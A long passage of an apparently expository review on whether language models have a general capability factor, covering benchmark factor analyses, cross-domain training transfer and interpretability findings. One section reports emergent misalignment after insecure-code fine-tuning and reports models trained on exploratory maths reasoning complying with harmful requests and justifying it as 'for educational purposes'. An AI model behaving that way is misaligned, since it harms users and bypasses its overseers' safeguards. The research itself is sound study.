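*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a thesis by Ryan Kearns, covers 4,395 models that anyone can download. They range from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Each model was tested on 19 sets of puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks on which earlier language models did no better than the average person. One set requires spotting sarcasm, and another tracking objects as people swap them.

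Kearns predicted each score from the parameter count, using an S-shaped curve that starts at the score expected from guessing. Model size accounted for between 12 and 52 per cent of the variation in scores, depending on the task. Removing its effect lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. The largest factor shrank by a fifth, from 11.70 to 9.34, and the number of factors larger than chance rose from five to six.

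Parameter count is an incomplete measure of scale, because developers can train two models of the same size on very different amounts of text. Some of the remaining correlation may therefore reflect resources. But another of Kearns's results suggests that size leaves much of the correlation unexplained. He hid one task at a time and predicted the highest fifth of its scores from the pattern among the rest. Predictions from parameter count alone had an average squared error of 3.56. Two methods that used the models' results on the other tasks had errors of 1.16 and 1.47, and the difference between those two could easily be due to chance.

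Kearns draws a stronger conclusion, that the general factor is "illusory" and merely stands in for size. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variance that the tasks share. His preferred model includes parameter count and stretches the score scale near the top and bottom, where progress tends to look slow. In this model, the three largest factors account for 41, 36 and 14 per cent.

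A version that only stretched the scale and ignored parameter count gave 41, 37 and 14 per cent. The change of scale therefore split the dominant factor, and also correcting for size made almost no difference. Kearns also allowed the factors to correlate, so a general factor could still sit above them, as *g* does in Carroll's hierarchy.

Among the smaller factors, tasks on the first, such as counting objects, improve even in fairly small models. Tasks on the second, such as spotting sarcasm, improve in larger models, and tasks on the third, such as tracking swapped objects, improve mostly in the largest. The three factors could reflect three abilities that develop at different model sizes, or one ability applied to increasingly difficult tasks.

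### Krakauer's rise and fall

Krakauer asks whether the common factor changes as the field develops. His data cover 39 models from February 2019 to December 2025 and 14 benchmarks, but 58 per cent of the possible scores are missing. To compare periods, he uses four benchmarks that test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition maths and writing short programs.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share of variance |
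|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that companies at first all built bigger models and trained them on more data, so all the scores rose together, but later began to specialise. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which did especially well on hard maths and science, appeared in the last period.

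The 64 per cent figure is almost useless as evidence of a fall, because it comes from only four models. Four models can differ from their average in only three independent ways, so the first component is bound to account for a large share of the variance. If the models' scores on four tests were unrelated, its share would still average about 60 per cent. We therefore cannot tell from this figure whether the common factor was strong, weak or absent. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a second factor.

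The earlier fall, from 92 to 80 per cent, has slightly better support, but it is based on comparing eight models with seven. A single correlation of 0.73 among seven models is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.96. The period with the higher figure was also longer, at 13 months rather than six. Scores were rising fast, by 34 percentage points a year in competition maths, so the longer period contains more of the shared trend that makes scores correlate. Krakauer treats the trend within a period as negligible, which is more reasonable for six months than for 13.

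Krakauer also corrected for release date across all 19 models that had taken the four tests and a fifth, on graduate-level science. Release date accounted for 47 to 72 per cent of the variation in scores, depending on the test. After he removed a straight-line trend over time, the first component's share of the variation fell from 90 to 77 per cent and the average correlation between tests fell from 0.82 to 0.71, but all ten correlations stayed positive. This is good evidence that the common factor in his data is not due to release date alone.

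On the same five tests, the models from April to September 2024 also gave 77 per cent. Krakauer takes the match to confirm that the factor has weakened. But the corrected sample combines models from the supposed peak with later ones, so its 77 per cent cannot show whether the factor was growing or shrinking.

He also reports a "rotation" of the factor, meaning a change in how much each test contributes to it. Adding DeepSeek V3 to the sample rotated the first component by 6.4 degrees. That is a small change, since the cosine of 6.4 degrees is 0.994 and identical directions have a cosine of 1. Leaving out GPT-4 rotated it by more than 3 degrees, so one unusual model can noticeably shift the result in a sample this small.

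### How saturated benchmarks lower correlations

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models all score close to the maximum. The average score of Krakauer's models on the five tests rose from 59 per cent in the period ending in March 2024 to 80 per cent in the next. As models bunch near the top of a test, luck and faulty questions account for more of the differences between their scores. Luck on one test is unrelated to luck on another, so the correlations between tests fall.

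Suppose models' true levels on each of four tests have a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 10 points, and chance adds variation with a standard deviation of 2 points. Suppose also that the true levels on any two tests correlate at 0.95. Real differences make up 10² / (10² + 2²) = 96 per cent of the variance in the scores, so the observed correlation is 0.95 × 0.96 = 0.91. The first component accounts for 94 per cent of the variance.

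Now suppose the models improve and the ceiling reduces the real differences to 2 points. Half of the variance is now chance, so the observed correlation is 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.48 and the first component accounts for 61 per cent. The true levels are as closely related as before, but the figures have fallen about as far as Krakauer's did. Real specialisation could produce the same fall, and his data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

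Krakauer notes that saturation makes a benchmark useless for factor analysis, but offers no correction for it. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined how tightly the best models' scores cluster on 60 widely used benchmarks and, according to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), found high or very high saturation in 29 of them. The rate was 55 per cent for benchmarks more than five years old and 43 per cent for those less than two years old, a difference that could be due to chance, so choosing recent benchmarks does not reliably avoid the problem. Replacing saturated tests with harder ones restores the differences between models, but a change in the factor may then come from the new tests.

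### Negative correlations that have to appear

Krakauer next removed the first component from the five tests. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. He interprets the negative correlations as trade-offs, in which models gain one kind of ability but lose some of another.

An average close to −0.24 would appear even if there were no trade-offs. If five tests contribute equally to the first component, removing it leaves each model with five residuals that add up to zero. A model with a positive residual on one test must have a negative residual on at least one other, just as one person can get more than a fifth of a cake only if someone else gets less. Let each residual have variance v, and let c be the average covariance between two of them (an unscaled version of their correlation). The variance of the sum is then

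5v + 20c = 0,

because the sum never varies. The average correlation, c/v, must therefore be −1/4, or −0.25. For k tests it is −1/(k − 1). *The Motivational Value Systems Questionnaire (MVSQ)* gives the same formula for questionnaires that make people rank their answers, where putting one answer higher means putting another lower. The five tests in Krakauer's analysis have nearly equal weights, from 0.44 to 0.46, so −0.24 is almost exactly what the arithmetic predicts.

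Brain researchers have had a similar dispute about whether to subtract the whole brain's average signal before comparing regions. Murphy and Fox had earlier taken opposite sides. In *Towards a consensus regarding global signal regression* (2017), they agree that the subtraction guarantees some negative correlations, but the mathematics does not determine which regions will have them.

For the same reason, the pattern of Krakauer's correlations is more informative than their average. After he removed the first component, school arithmetic still correlated with programming at 0.53, and competition maths with graduate science at 0.59, but school arithmetic correlated with graduate science at −0.80. Krakauer concludes that one group of tests measures carrying out procedures and another measures reasoning.

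The groups may be real, but they also separate easier tests from harder ones. Models mastered school arithmetic before graduate science, and this alone could make scores in the two groups change differently over time. The correlation between competition maths and graduate science was also unstable, falling from 0.92 to 0.13 between two periods with seven models each.

The case for trade-offs is even weaker. When Krakauer removed the effect of date but kept the general factor, school arithmetic and graduate science correlated at 0.47, so models that were unusually good at one for their date tended to be good at the other too. A negative residual correlation shows only that models have relative strengths, just as a decathlete who is excellent at every event may still be better at throwing than at running.

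A common factor remains in Krakauer's data after the correction for date, perhaps with smaller groups of related tests beneath it. In every analysis with enough models to check, only the first factor was larger than chance would produce. The rise and fall described in his title is still a reasonable hypothesis, but he has too few models and too many saturated tests to establish it.

### Twelve benchmarks in July 2026

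Zhu used a larger and more recent dataset, taken from the public leaderboard of the testing firm Artificial Analysis on 6 July 2026. The main analysis covers 96 configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks. A configuration is a model with a particular setting, such as how much it reasons before answering, so one model can appear several times. Four of the benchmarks test economically useful work, including banking and command-line tasks. The other eight cover scientific knowledge, coding, long documents and following instructions.

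The first component accounted for 79.4 per cent of the total variance. Only one factor was larger than chance would produce. The second had a size of 0.91, while random data of the same shape would often give more than 1.

Zhu extracted three factors to measure how dominant the first was, because a single factor would account for all of the common variance by definition. The first factor accounted for 74.5 per cent, which fell to 59.6 per cent after Zhu removed the effect of release date from every benchmark. This fall of 14.9 percentage points was just short of the 15 points that Zhu had decided in advance to count as substantial. The shortfall hardly matters, because the 95 per cent interval for the change runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7.

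The result also depends on how Zhu prepared the data. With one configuration for each of 89 models, the first factor's share was 90.2 per cent before the correction, which lowered it by 24.1 points. With all 96 configurations, replacing scores with ranks gave an uncorrected share of 94.5 per cent, and stretching the ends of the score scale gave 91.8 per cent. In Kearns's thesis, a similar stretching had broken up the dominant factor. Kearns allowed correlated factors to divide the common variance, while Zhu calculated the shares before rotating the factors to make them easier to interpret, so a factor's "share" can mean quite different things in the two analyses.

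Zhu chose the 15-point threshold believing that Kearns's correction for size had cut the dominant factor from 72 to 41 per cent. Zhu later acknowledged misreading Kearns, but kept the threshold because it was part of the original plan.

| Study | Sample | Effect removed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | 4,395 models, 19 tasks | Parameter count | Average correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |
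| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 tests | Release date | First component's share of total variance | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations, 12 tests | Release date | First factor's share of common variance | 74.5% | 59.6% |

### Why one factor can fit while several predict better

Zhu also tested whether a single number is enough for prediction by hiding one economic benchmark at a time and predicting each configuration's score on it from the other 11 benchmarks. A linear method, which takes a weighted sum of its inputs, explained 77 per cent of the variation when its only input was the average score on the other benchmarks. With three factors as inputs, it explained 81 per cent. This reduced the unexplained variation by about a sixth, a larger improvement than chance would easily produce. Predictions for the eight non-economic benchmarks also improved.

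The structural test found only one factor, but three factors predicted better than one number. Both results can be right, because a second factor needed a size of at least 1.57, or 13 per cent of the total variance in 12 benchmarks, to pass the structural test, while a much smaller pattern can improve a prediction.

Suppose general capability accounts for 72 per cent of the variance in each of 12 benchmarks, and two of them, which test customer service, share another 15 per cent. The shared 15 per cent would produce a second component with a size of only about 0.4, so the structural test would ignore it and find one large dimension. But adding a model's score on one customer-service test to its general capability would raise the share of variance explained in the other from 72 to 80 per cent, so a company that wants to predict customer-service performance should use both.

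Whether several factors predicted better than a single average depended on the method. Zhu also tried two methods based on decision trees, which sort models into groups using a series of thresholds, such as whether a factor score is above 0.5. With these, the average predicted better on all four economic benchmarks. Both were less accurate than the linear method even with the average as their only input, and they got worse with three inputs. Trees need a lot of data to place their thresholds well, and 96 configurations were probably too few. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that one number is enough. But Zhu had not chosen a method in advance, so the linear result needs repeating on new data.

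The prediction test also does not show that economic benchmarks measure something academic benchmarks don't. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three were still among the 11 benchmarks used to predict it. A stricter test would hide all four at once.

### Stability over time

The common factor has survived each correction so far, which counts against the idea that it measures little more than release date or size. We do not yet know whether its strength is stable from year to year. Only Krakauer compared periods, and his samples are too small to settle the question. Kearns and Zhu each analysed a single leaderboard, and the difference between their results is not evidence of a trend because they used different models and tests.

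A proper comparison would give the same tests to dozens of separately developed models from each of several years. The tests would need to be hard enough to leave the newest models room to improve, but easy enough for the oldest to score above chance. The spread of ability among models would also need to be similar in each year, since a narrower spread lowers correlations by itself.

Even a stable factor would be less useful for choosing between models of the same age than the uncorrected figures suggest. If scores follow a bell curve, lowering Krakauer's average correlation from 0.82 to 0.71 raises the chance that two tests rank a pair of models in opposite orders from about 19 to 25 per cent.

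## Training experiments on transfer between tasks

If a language model's capabilities are as separate as programs in a bundle, training it on one kind of task should not improve its performance on others. Researchers can look for signs of this separateness by training a copy of a model on one kind of task and comparing it with the original on other tasks. The two differ only in the extra training, so neither a bigger budget nor a later release date can explain a difference in their scores.

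People who hold the mechanism view expect improvements to spread to every task that uses the shared process. On the breadth view, it doesn't matter whether improvements spread, since a system can do many things well even if none of them helps another. The summary view is compatible with almost any pattern, but it fits best when some tasks improve and others don't.

The experiments therefore mainly test the mechanism view. A failure to transfer is more informative than a success, because wide transfer could come from many overlapping processes as easily as from one. In Thomson's model, any two tests share about half of their processes, so strengthening all the processes used in one test would raise every other score by about half as much.

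### From mathematics to other subjects

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, only on maths problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own solutions and training makes those with correct answers more likely. Another learned by imitation, also called supervised fine-tuning, in which it was trained to reproduce a larger model's worked solutions.

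| Test | Before training (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) | After imitation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (MATH500) | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Common sense (MC-TACO) | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

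Both copies became much better at maths. The copy trained by reinforcement learning also improved on all eight other tests, including three not in the table. The copy trained by imitation improved at science and planning but got worse on the other six tests. Training in maths can therefore help with other subjects, but a model can also get better at maths while getting worse on most of the other tests.

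Huan and colleagues found the same contrast among more than 20 existing models, and it fitted a popular slogan, "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" (SFT is supervised fine-tuning and RL is reinforcement learning). Two experiments from 2026 suggest that the slogan is too simple. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) used SFT to train the same base model on 20,480 maths problems. After one pass through the data, they too found weak transfer. After eight passes, programming scores had risen from 37.5 to 55.1 per cent and science scores from 44.1 to 63.3. Scores for following instructions fell at first but ended at 68.9 per cent, above their starting point of 64.2.

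The amount of data also matters. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), reinforcement learning used eight attempts at each problem, while imitation used a single solution. When the researchers also used eight attempts per problem for imitation, including wrong ones, it did about as well as reinforcement learning on general reasoning. Imitating a mixture of solutions from two models worked better than reinforcement learning, but 90 per cent of those solutions came from the model that reinforcement learning had already improved. Imitation can evidently pass on a skill that transfers, but these results don't show that it could have produced the skill by itself.

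Ren and colleagues' best evidence that something general can transfer comes from training on a toy game called Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 26 from 3, 5 and 7 with 3 × 7 + 5. The game contains no science or programming, but the worked solutions include a lot of trial and error, checking and backing out of dead ends. Training on them raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score from 44.1 to 53.0 per cent in science, from 37.5 to 43.8 per cent in programming, and from 14.7 to 41.7 per cent on AIME24, a set of competition maths problems. Training on real maths solutions with the exploratory thinking removed raised the AIME24 score only to 17.0 per cent.

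So a way of working can transfer better than subject matter, at least in a capable model. InternLM2.5-20B, which has more parameters but weaker reasoning, improved only from 1.7 to 2.3 per cent on the competition problems after the same Countdown training. When Ren and colleagues trained Qwen models of four sizes on the maths data, the largest improved on the widest range of tests. The smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters, improved little or not at all on any test and kept writing long answers. Results from models of this size may therefore underestimate transfer in the strongest models.

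### Which subjects help which

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each training run used 3,000 problems from one of six subjects. Scores in maths, programming and science rose readily after training on other subjects. Scores on logic puzzles, questions about tables and predicting what a program will do improved little unless the model was trained on those tasks. Even in maths and programming, training on other subjects raised scores much more on easy tests than on hard ones.

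*When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with a 4-billion-parameter model and 5,000 problems per subject. Its logic problems were about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The table shows gains in percentage points.

| Trained on | Maths | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
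| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Training on logic improved maths scores almost as much as training on maths did, but training on maths improved logic scores only about an eighth as much as training on logic did. If one reasoning process limited performance in both subjects, we would expect training on maths to help more with logic. Small differences in the table mean little, because the four runs' first maths scores ranged from 36 to 42 per cent even though all four started from the same model.

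The science column needs even more caution. The questions have four options, so guessing would score 25 per cent, but the model started at about 10 per cent, probably because it was failing to give answers in a form the grading software could read. After maths training it scored 19.6 per cent, which is still worse than guessing, so the 9-point gain is little evidence that it had learned to reason about science.

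Training a model on one subject can also make it worse at another. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on maths, its science score fell from 38.3 to 25.4 per cent. When they reversed the order, its science score reached 40.8 per cent. Cheng and colleagues compared training on hard maths problems with training on a mixture of easy and hard ones. The model trained on the hard set did better at maths, but it scored 73.1 per cent on a test of simple programming tasks, compared with 82.3 per cent for the model trained on the mixture.

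Training on one task often improves performance on similar ones. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), training a model to haggle in one price-negotiation game raised its score in another from 0.174 to 0.491, but training it to schedule meetings made it much worse at haggling and at negotiating a job offer. A plausible explanation from *Gym-V* (2026), which measured transfer between visual tasks, is that training can teach a default strategy that works for one task but is wrong for another.

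These results count against the simplest version of the mechanism view, in which one process produces nearly all of a system's abilities and any improvement to it raises performance on every task. A version that combines a shared process with a lot of specialised knowledge could still be right. Damage from later training does not refute this version, since the training may have changed how the model uses the shared process.

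### New learning or existing skill

Before this training begins, developers pretrain the language model on an enormous amount of text, which includes a lot of maths and programming but probably few puzzles about knights and knaves. Cheng and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both suspect that training on almost any subject draws out maths skill the model already had, but that the model has to learn how to solve the puzzles.

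Much of what looks like transfer between tasks in language models may be better use of skills they already have. The models may be like a pupil who knows French but loses marks because she fills in the answer sheet wrongly. If a history teacher shows her how to fill it in, her French mark will rise without her learning any more French.

Cheng and colleagues cite experiments in which models got better at maths even when researchers gave rewards at random. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the training must have drawn on something already in the model. The effect was strong in Qwen models and much weaker in others. Huan, Hou, Cheng, Yang and their colleagues all did their main training experiments on Qwen models, so their results may not hold as well elsewhere. However, Ren and colleagues also found late gains outside maths in models from other developers.

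Researchers can test whether a model had a skill before further training by giving the original model many attempts at each problem. Suppose the original solves a problem 3 per cent of the time, and further training raises this to 60 per cent. With 64 attempts, the original has a 1 − 0.97⁶⁴ = 86 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. It could therefore already solve the problem, and the training made it far more useful without giving it a new ability.

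Cheng and colleagues applied this test to models they had trained on all six subjects together. On competition maths, the original 7-billion-parameter model caught up with the trained one by 64 attempts. The trained models could solve some zebra puzzles, which give clues about a row of houses and ask who lives where, that the originals could not, but these puzzles were part of the training. The clearest evidence of new learning therefore came from a task the models had practised, whereas transfer was clearest in subjects they probably already knew.

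The test is imperfect because it counts lucky guesses as successes and its results depend on how much randomness the tester allows in the answers. Cheng and colleagues advise treating the test as informative but not conclusive.

### Models whose pretraining is known or restricted

A better solution is to control what a model learns from the start. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained small models of 100 million parameters only on artificial arithmetic problems. The same calculation could appear in different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. In pretraining, the models saw problems of up to 20 steps in one setting but only two-step problems, or none, in the other. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally.

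When the second setting had made up none or 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning failed to produce good results in it, although the models had already practised the same calculations in the first setting. With 1 per cent, they succeeded even on 20-step problems. A little prior exposure was therefore enough to make a large difference. (One per cent of the pretraining data was still roughly 100 million tokens, or pieces of text.)

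A model that has never seen the words for a school in training may fail because it cannot read the problem, so the failure does not show that the models' arithmetic was tied to one setting. The success is not pure transfer, because half of the later practice was in the second setting. But the experiment rules out prior learning of long problems in the second setting during pretraining, which nobody can rule out for a commercial model.

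Zhang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning could take the models beyond what they had learned in pretraining. The models were pretrained on problems of up to 10 steps. Reinforcement learning on problems of 11 to 14 steps then raised their success on longer problems, even when they had 128 attempts at each. Training on much easier or much harder problems helped less. Later training can evidently build new skills from familiar steps if the new problems are only slightly too hard for the model.

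Other controlled experiments also find that the results of later training depend heavily on earlier training. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained models from scratch on chess games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Models that predicted moves better after pretraining usually ended up solving puzzles better. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) argues that brief later training rarely adds basic skills that pretraining left out, and that adding them takes about as long as pretraining.

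Artificial problems give good control, but they are much less varied than the tasks people have in mind when they call a system general. Historical text is a compromise between control and variety. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on English text from before 1931, when there were no digital computers. They showed models trained on this text a few short Python programs and asked them to write others.

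With 100 attempts at each problem, the models solved some, and larger models did slightly better. But every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, a model was given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. The models did generalise to an unfamiliar field, but only a little. A model with the same design, trained on modern web pages, did far better, as expected, because those pages included code.

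Scanning errors in old books make them worse training material, so some of the gap in this comparison may have nothing to do with generality. Modern facts also got past the filters, and the model had learned about the United Nations. This matters little for the Python test unless texts about programming got through too, but it would invalidate a test of whether the model could predict events of the 1940s.

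Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, used stricter methods for a model with an earlier cut-off. When they trained it to follow instructions, they allowed only answers whose words came from old documents, apart from a short list of common function words. They still could not guarantee that nothing modern had got in. Their model also did worse than the 1930 model on general tests, as expected for a smaller model trained on less text. Excluding more modern material leaves less text to train on.

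### Narrow training with wide effects

A small amount of training can sometimes change a model's behaviour well beyond the task it was trained on. Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on their work, the models also began to give toxic and other harmful answers to ordinary questions unrelated to code. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the researchers presented as teaching material.

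The change that spread was in the models' disposition, meaning a tendency to use existing abilities in a certain way, so the result is weaker evidence for a single mechanism than it appears. The models had read toxic text in pretraining and could already produce it. Similarly, a person can decide to lie about every subject they know and start the same day, but becoming competent in every subject would take years of study. The teaching-material version supports this reading. It also contained insecure code but did not make the models hostile, so learning to write such code was evidently not enough to cause the wider change.

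Ren and colleagues found a milder case, in which models complied with more harmful requests after training on maths solutions that included exploratory thinking. Self-justifications, such as a remark that the information was "for educational purposes", appeared in 67 per cent of the answers to such requests, compared with 6 per cent before training. Maths problems do not teach how to commit crimes, but Ren and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to look for ways around obstacles and then did the same with their own refusals.

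Part of what transfers from Countdown may also be a disposition to check answers and try again. This habit would help with almost any problem that a model already knows enough to solve, which would explain why the stronger models gained more. It would help much less where the model lacks the facts. Countdown training raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score on competition maths by 27 points, but raised its score on MMLU-Pro, a test that relies heavily on broad knowledge, by less than 4.

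## Shared and separate machinery inside language models

Researchers can look inside a model for the parts that produce its abilities instead of relying on test scores. They can read every number it computes, change some of them and run it again, which nobody can do with a brain.

### How researchers look for a mechanism

A language model is a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between the words of a text, and a block of neurons processes the information at each word. A neuron here is a number the model computes, also called its activity.

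Suppose a researcher wants to know which neurons a model uses for addition. She gives it two nearly identical problems, 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and records the activity of every neuron on both. Then she runs the first problem again, but replaces one neuron's activity with its value from the second. If the answer shifts from 101 towards 102, that neuron carries information the model uses to add. Models have millions of neurons, so researchers usually estimate the effect of each one with a formula:

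(activity on the original − activity on the alternative) × sensitivity of the answer to that neuron.

Researchers then disable the highest-scoring neurons, which they call ablation, and see which tasks the model does worse on. The simplest way is to set the neurons' activity to zero, but Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, warn that activity is seldom zero in normal use, so the unusual value could itself do the damage. Substituting values from another input avoids this problem. Researchers also look for a "circuit", a small set of parts that can still do the task when everything else is disabled.

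On the mechanism view, disabling the parts of a model that matter for arithmetic should damage many other abilities too. If the mechanisms are separate, it should damage only arithmetic. However, damage to every task could also mean that the disabled parts supply something basic that all the tasks need, as electricity does for both payroll and legal work in an office, rather than a general skill. A lack of damage can also mislead, because other parts of the model may compensate for the disabled ones.

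### Features that several languages share

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a second network to re-express the neurons of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as 30 million "features", many of which correspond to recognisable concepts.

When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and promoted the answer, Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered Sacramento. So it was using an intermediate step that works for more than one state. It also had a shortcut from the question to Austin, so even this one answer came from two routes.

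The model also shares features between languages. According to Anthropic, some of the same features are active in English, French and Chinese. Willison (2025), in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, notes that the same prompt in three languages uses similar circuits. The summary *Tracing the Thoughts of LLMs* gives the concepts "small" and "opposite" as examples and reports that larger models share more. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained models on different mixtures of languages and found that they used highly similar features for the same content but separate machinery to produce each language.

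This is good evidence against a separate program for each language, but much weaker evidence for a general reasoning process, because a shared concept of "opposite" does not help with tax law. Lindsey and colleagues also say that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are successes.

Other studies find sharing among closely related tasks. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) studied 67 features of English grammar in seven models and found that different kinds of agreement, such as between subject and verb, use the same units. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) found that 73 per cent of the attention heads a model used for a task were the same whether the prompt gave instructions or examples. Unrelated tasks often used different heads.

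### Arithmetic by many partial rules

Arithmetic is a good place to look for a compact mechanism, because the method children learn at school works for any two numbers. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J use a different method for problems such as 226 − 68.

In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers, or 1.5 per cent of the layer, were enough to get most arithmetic answers right. Most of these neurons followed a simple rule. One became active when the answer to a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it slightly raised the chance of every answer in that range. Others responded to different patterns, such as even numbers. No single rule gives 158, but the small effects of many neurons add up to make it the most likely answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of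 heuristics".

They tested the account by disabling all the neurons that followed one rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems. Disabling 25 relevant neurons per layer in Pythia-6.9B reduced accuracy almost to zero.

Even the four arithmetic operations are partly separate. Roughly 45 per cent of the important neurons for each one are unique to it, and the rest overlap. The models read numbers up to a limit (1,000 for Llama3-8B) as single symbols, and Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that a model that reads one digit at a time might learn something closer to the school method.

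### Units that language tasks depend on

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) borrowed a test that neuroscientists use to find language areas in the brain. They gave 18 models 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, and picked out the units that responded most strongly to the sentences. They disabled these units in ten of the models.

With the top 1 per cent of units disabled, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", but with the same number of random units disabled, it still produced "jumps over the lazy dog". Disabling only the top 0.125 per cent lowered scores on language tests by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units.

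So a small part of each model matters far more for language than the rest does, but this does not show that language is separate from other abilities. People with damage to their language areas can often still do arithmetic and reason, whereas AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that a model without its language units cannot understand any question put to it in words. These units may support the model's other abilities as well as language.

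The same approach found specialised units for demanding reasoning in only three of ten models, and for understanding other people's beliefs in four. None of the models had more than 13 billion parameters. Each ability had only one benchmark, so the differences may come from the test as much as from the models.

### Larger models and more tasks

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence so far on larger models. The researchers studied six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks, divided into four groups based on networks in the human brain. For each task, they found the most important 0.1 per cent of neurons, disabled them, and tested the model on a different task.

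| Group whose neurons they disabled | Drop on other tasks in the group (points) | Drop on tasks outside the group (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Maths, logic and code | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Averaged over all pairs of tasks, accuracy fell by 25.9 points within a group and 2.5 points between groups. The pattern held in every model, although the difference for social reasoning could be due to chance. The small drop between groups is hard to reconcile with the idea that one process accounts for most of the performance in all four groups. But neurons that matter for one kind of maths, logic or code problem often matter for the others, which is equally hard to reconcile with a separate program for every task.

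The tasks in a group also resemble each other in wording. For example, seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template. To check whether wording explained the result, Han and colleagues ran the analysis on GPT-2, a much smaller model that fails nearly all the reasoning tasks. GPT-2's neurons did not separate the three kinds of reasoning, even though the wording was the same, so wording is unlikely to explain the whole result.

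The separation is strongest among the few most important neurons. In Qwen2.5-32B, disabling the top 0.1 per cent lowered accuracy by 18.3 points on tasks in the same group and 2.0 points on tasks in other groups. Disabling the top 5 per cent lowered it by 43.0 and 16.6 points, so the ratio fell from about 9 to 2.6. Specialised neurons seem to sit among many others that contribute a little to several kinds of task.

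The overlap figures support the same conclusion. Two tasks in the same group share about 23 per cent of their top neurons, compared with about 6 per cent for two tasks in different groups. Both figures are well above the 0.1 per cent that two random sets of this size would share.

### Why the answer depends on the size of the parts

Han and colleagues looked only at neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared neurons with larger parts (attention heads and whole blocks of neurons) in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks included addition, logic and school science.

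At the level of heads and blocks, the tasks appeared to share one mechanism. Disabling a task's own circuit hurt its performance by only 0.7 points more than disabling another task's circuit. At the level of neurons, disabling a task's own circuit did far more damage than disabling another's. Both results can be true because a block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can use the same block but different neurons within it.

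The neuron-level circuits have a different problem. They barely describe the task, because typically only about 4 per cent of the neurons that mattered for one example also mattered for at least half of the others. For heads and blocks, the figure was 89 per cent.

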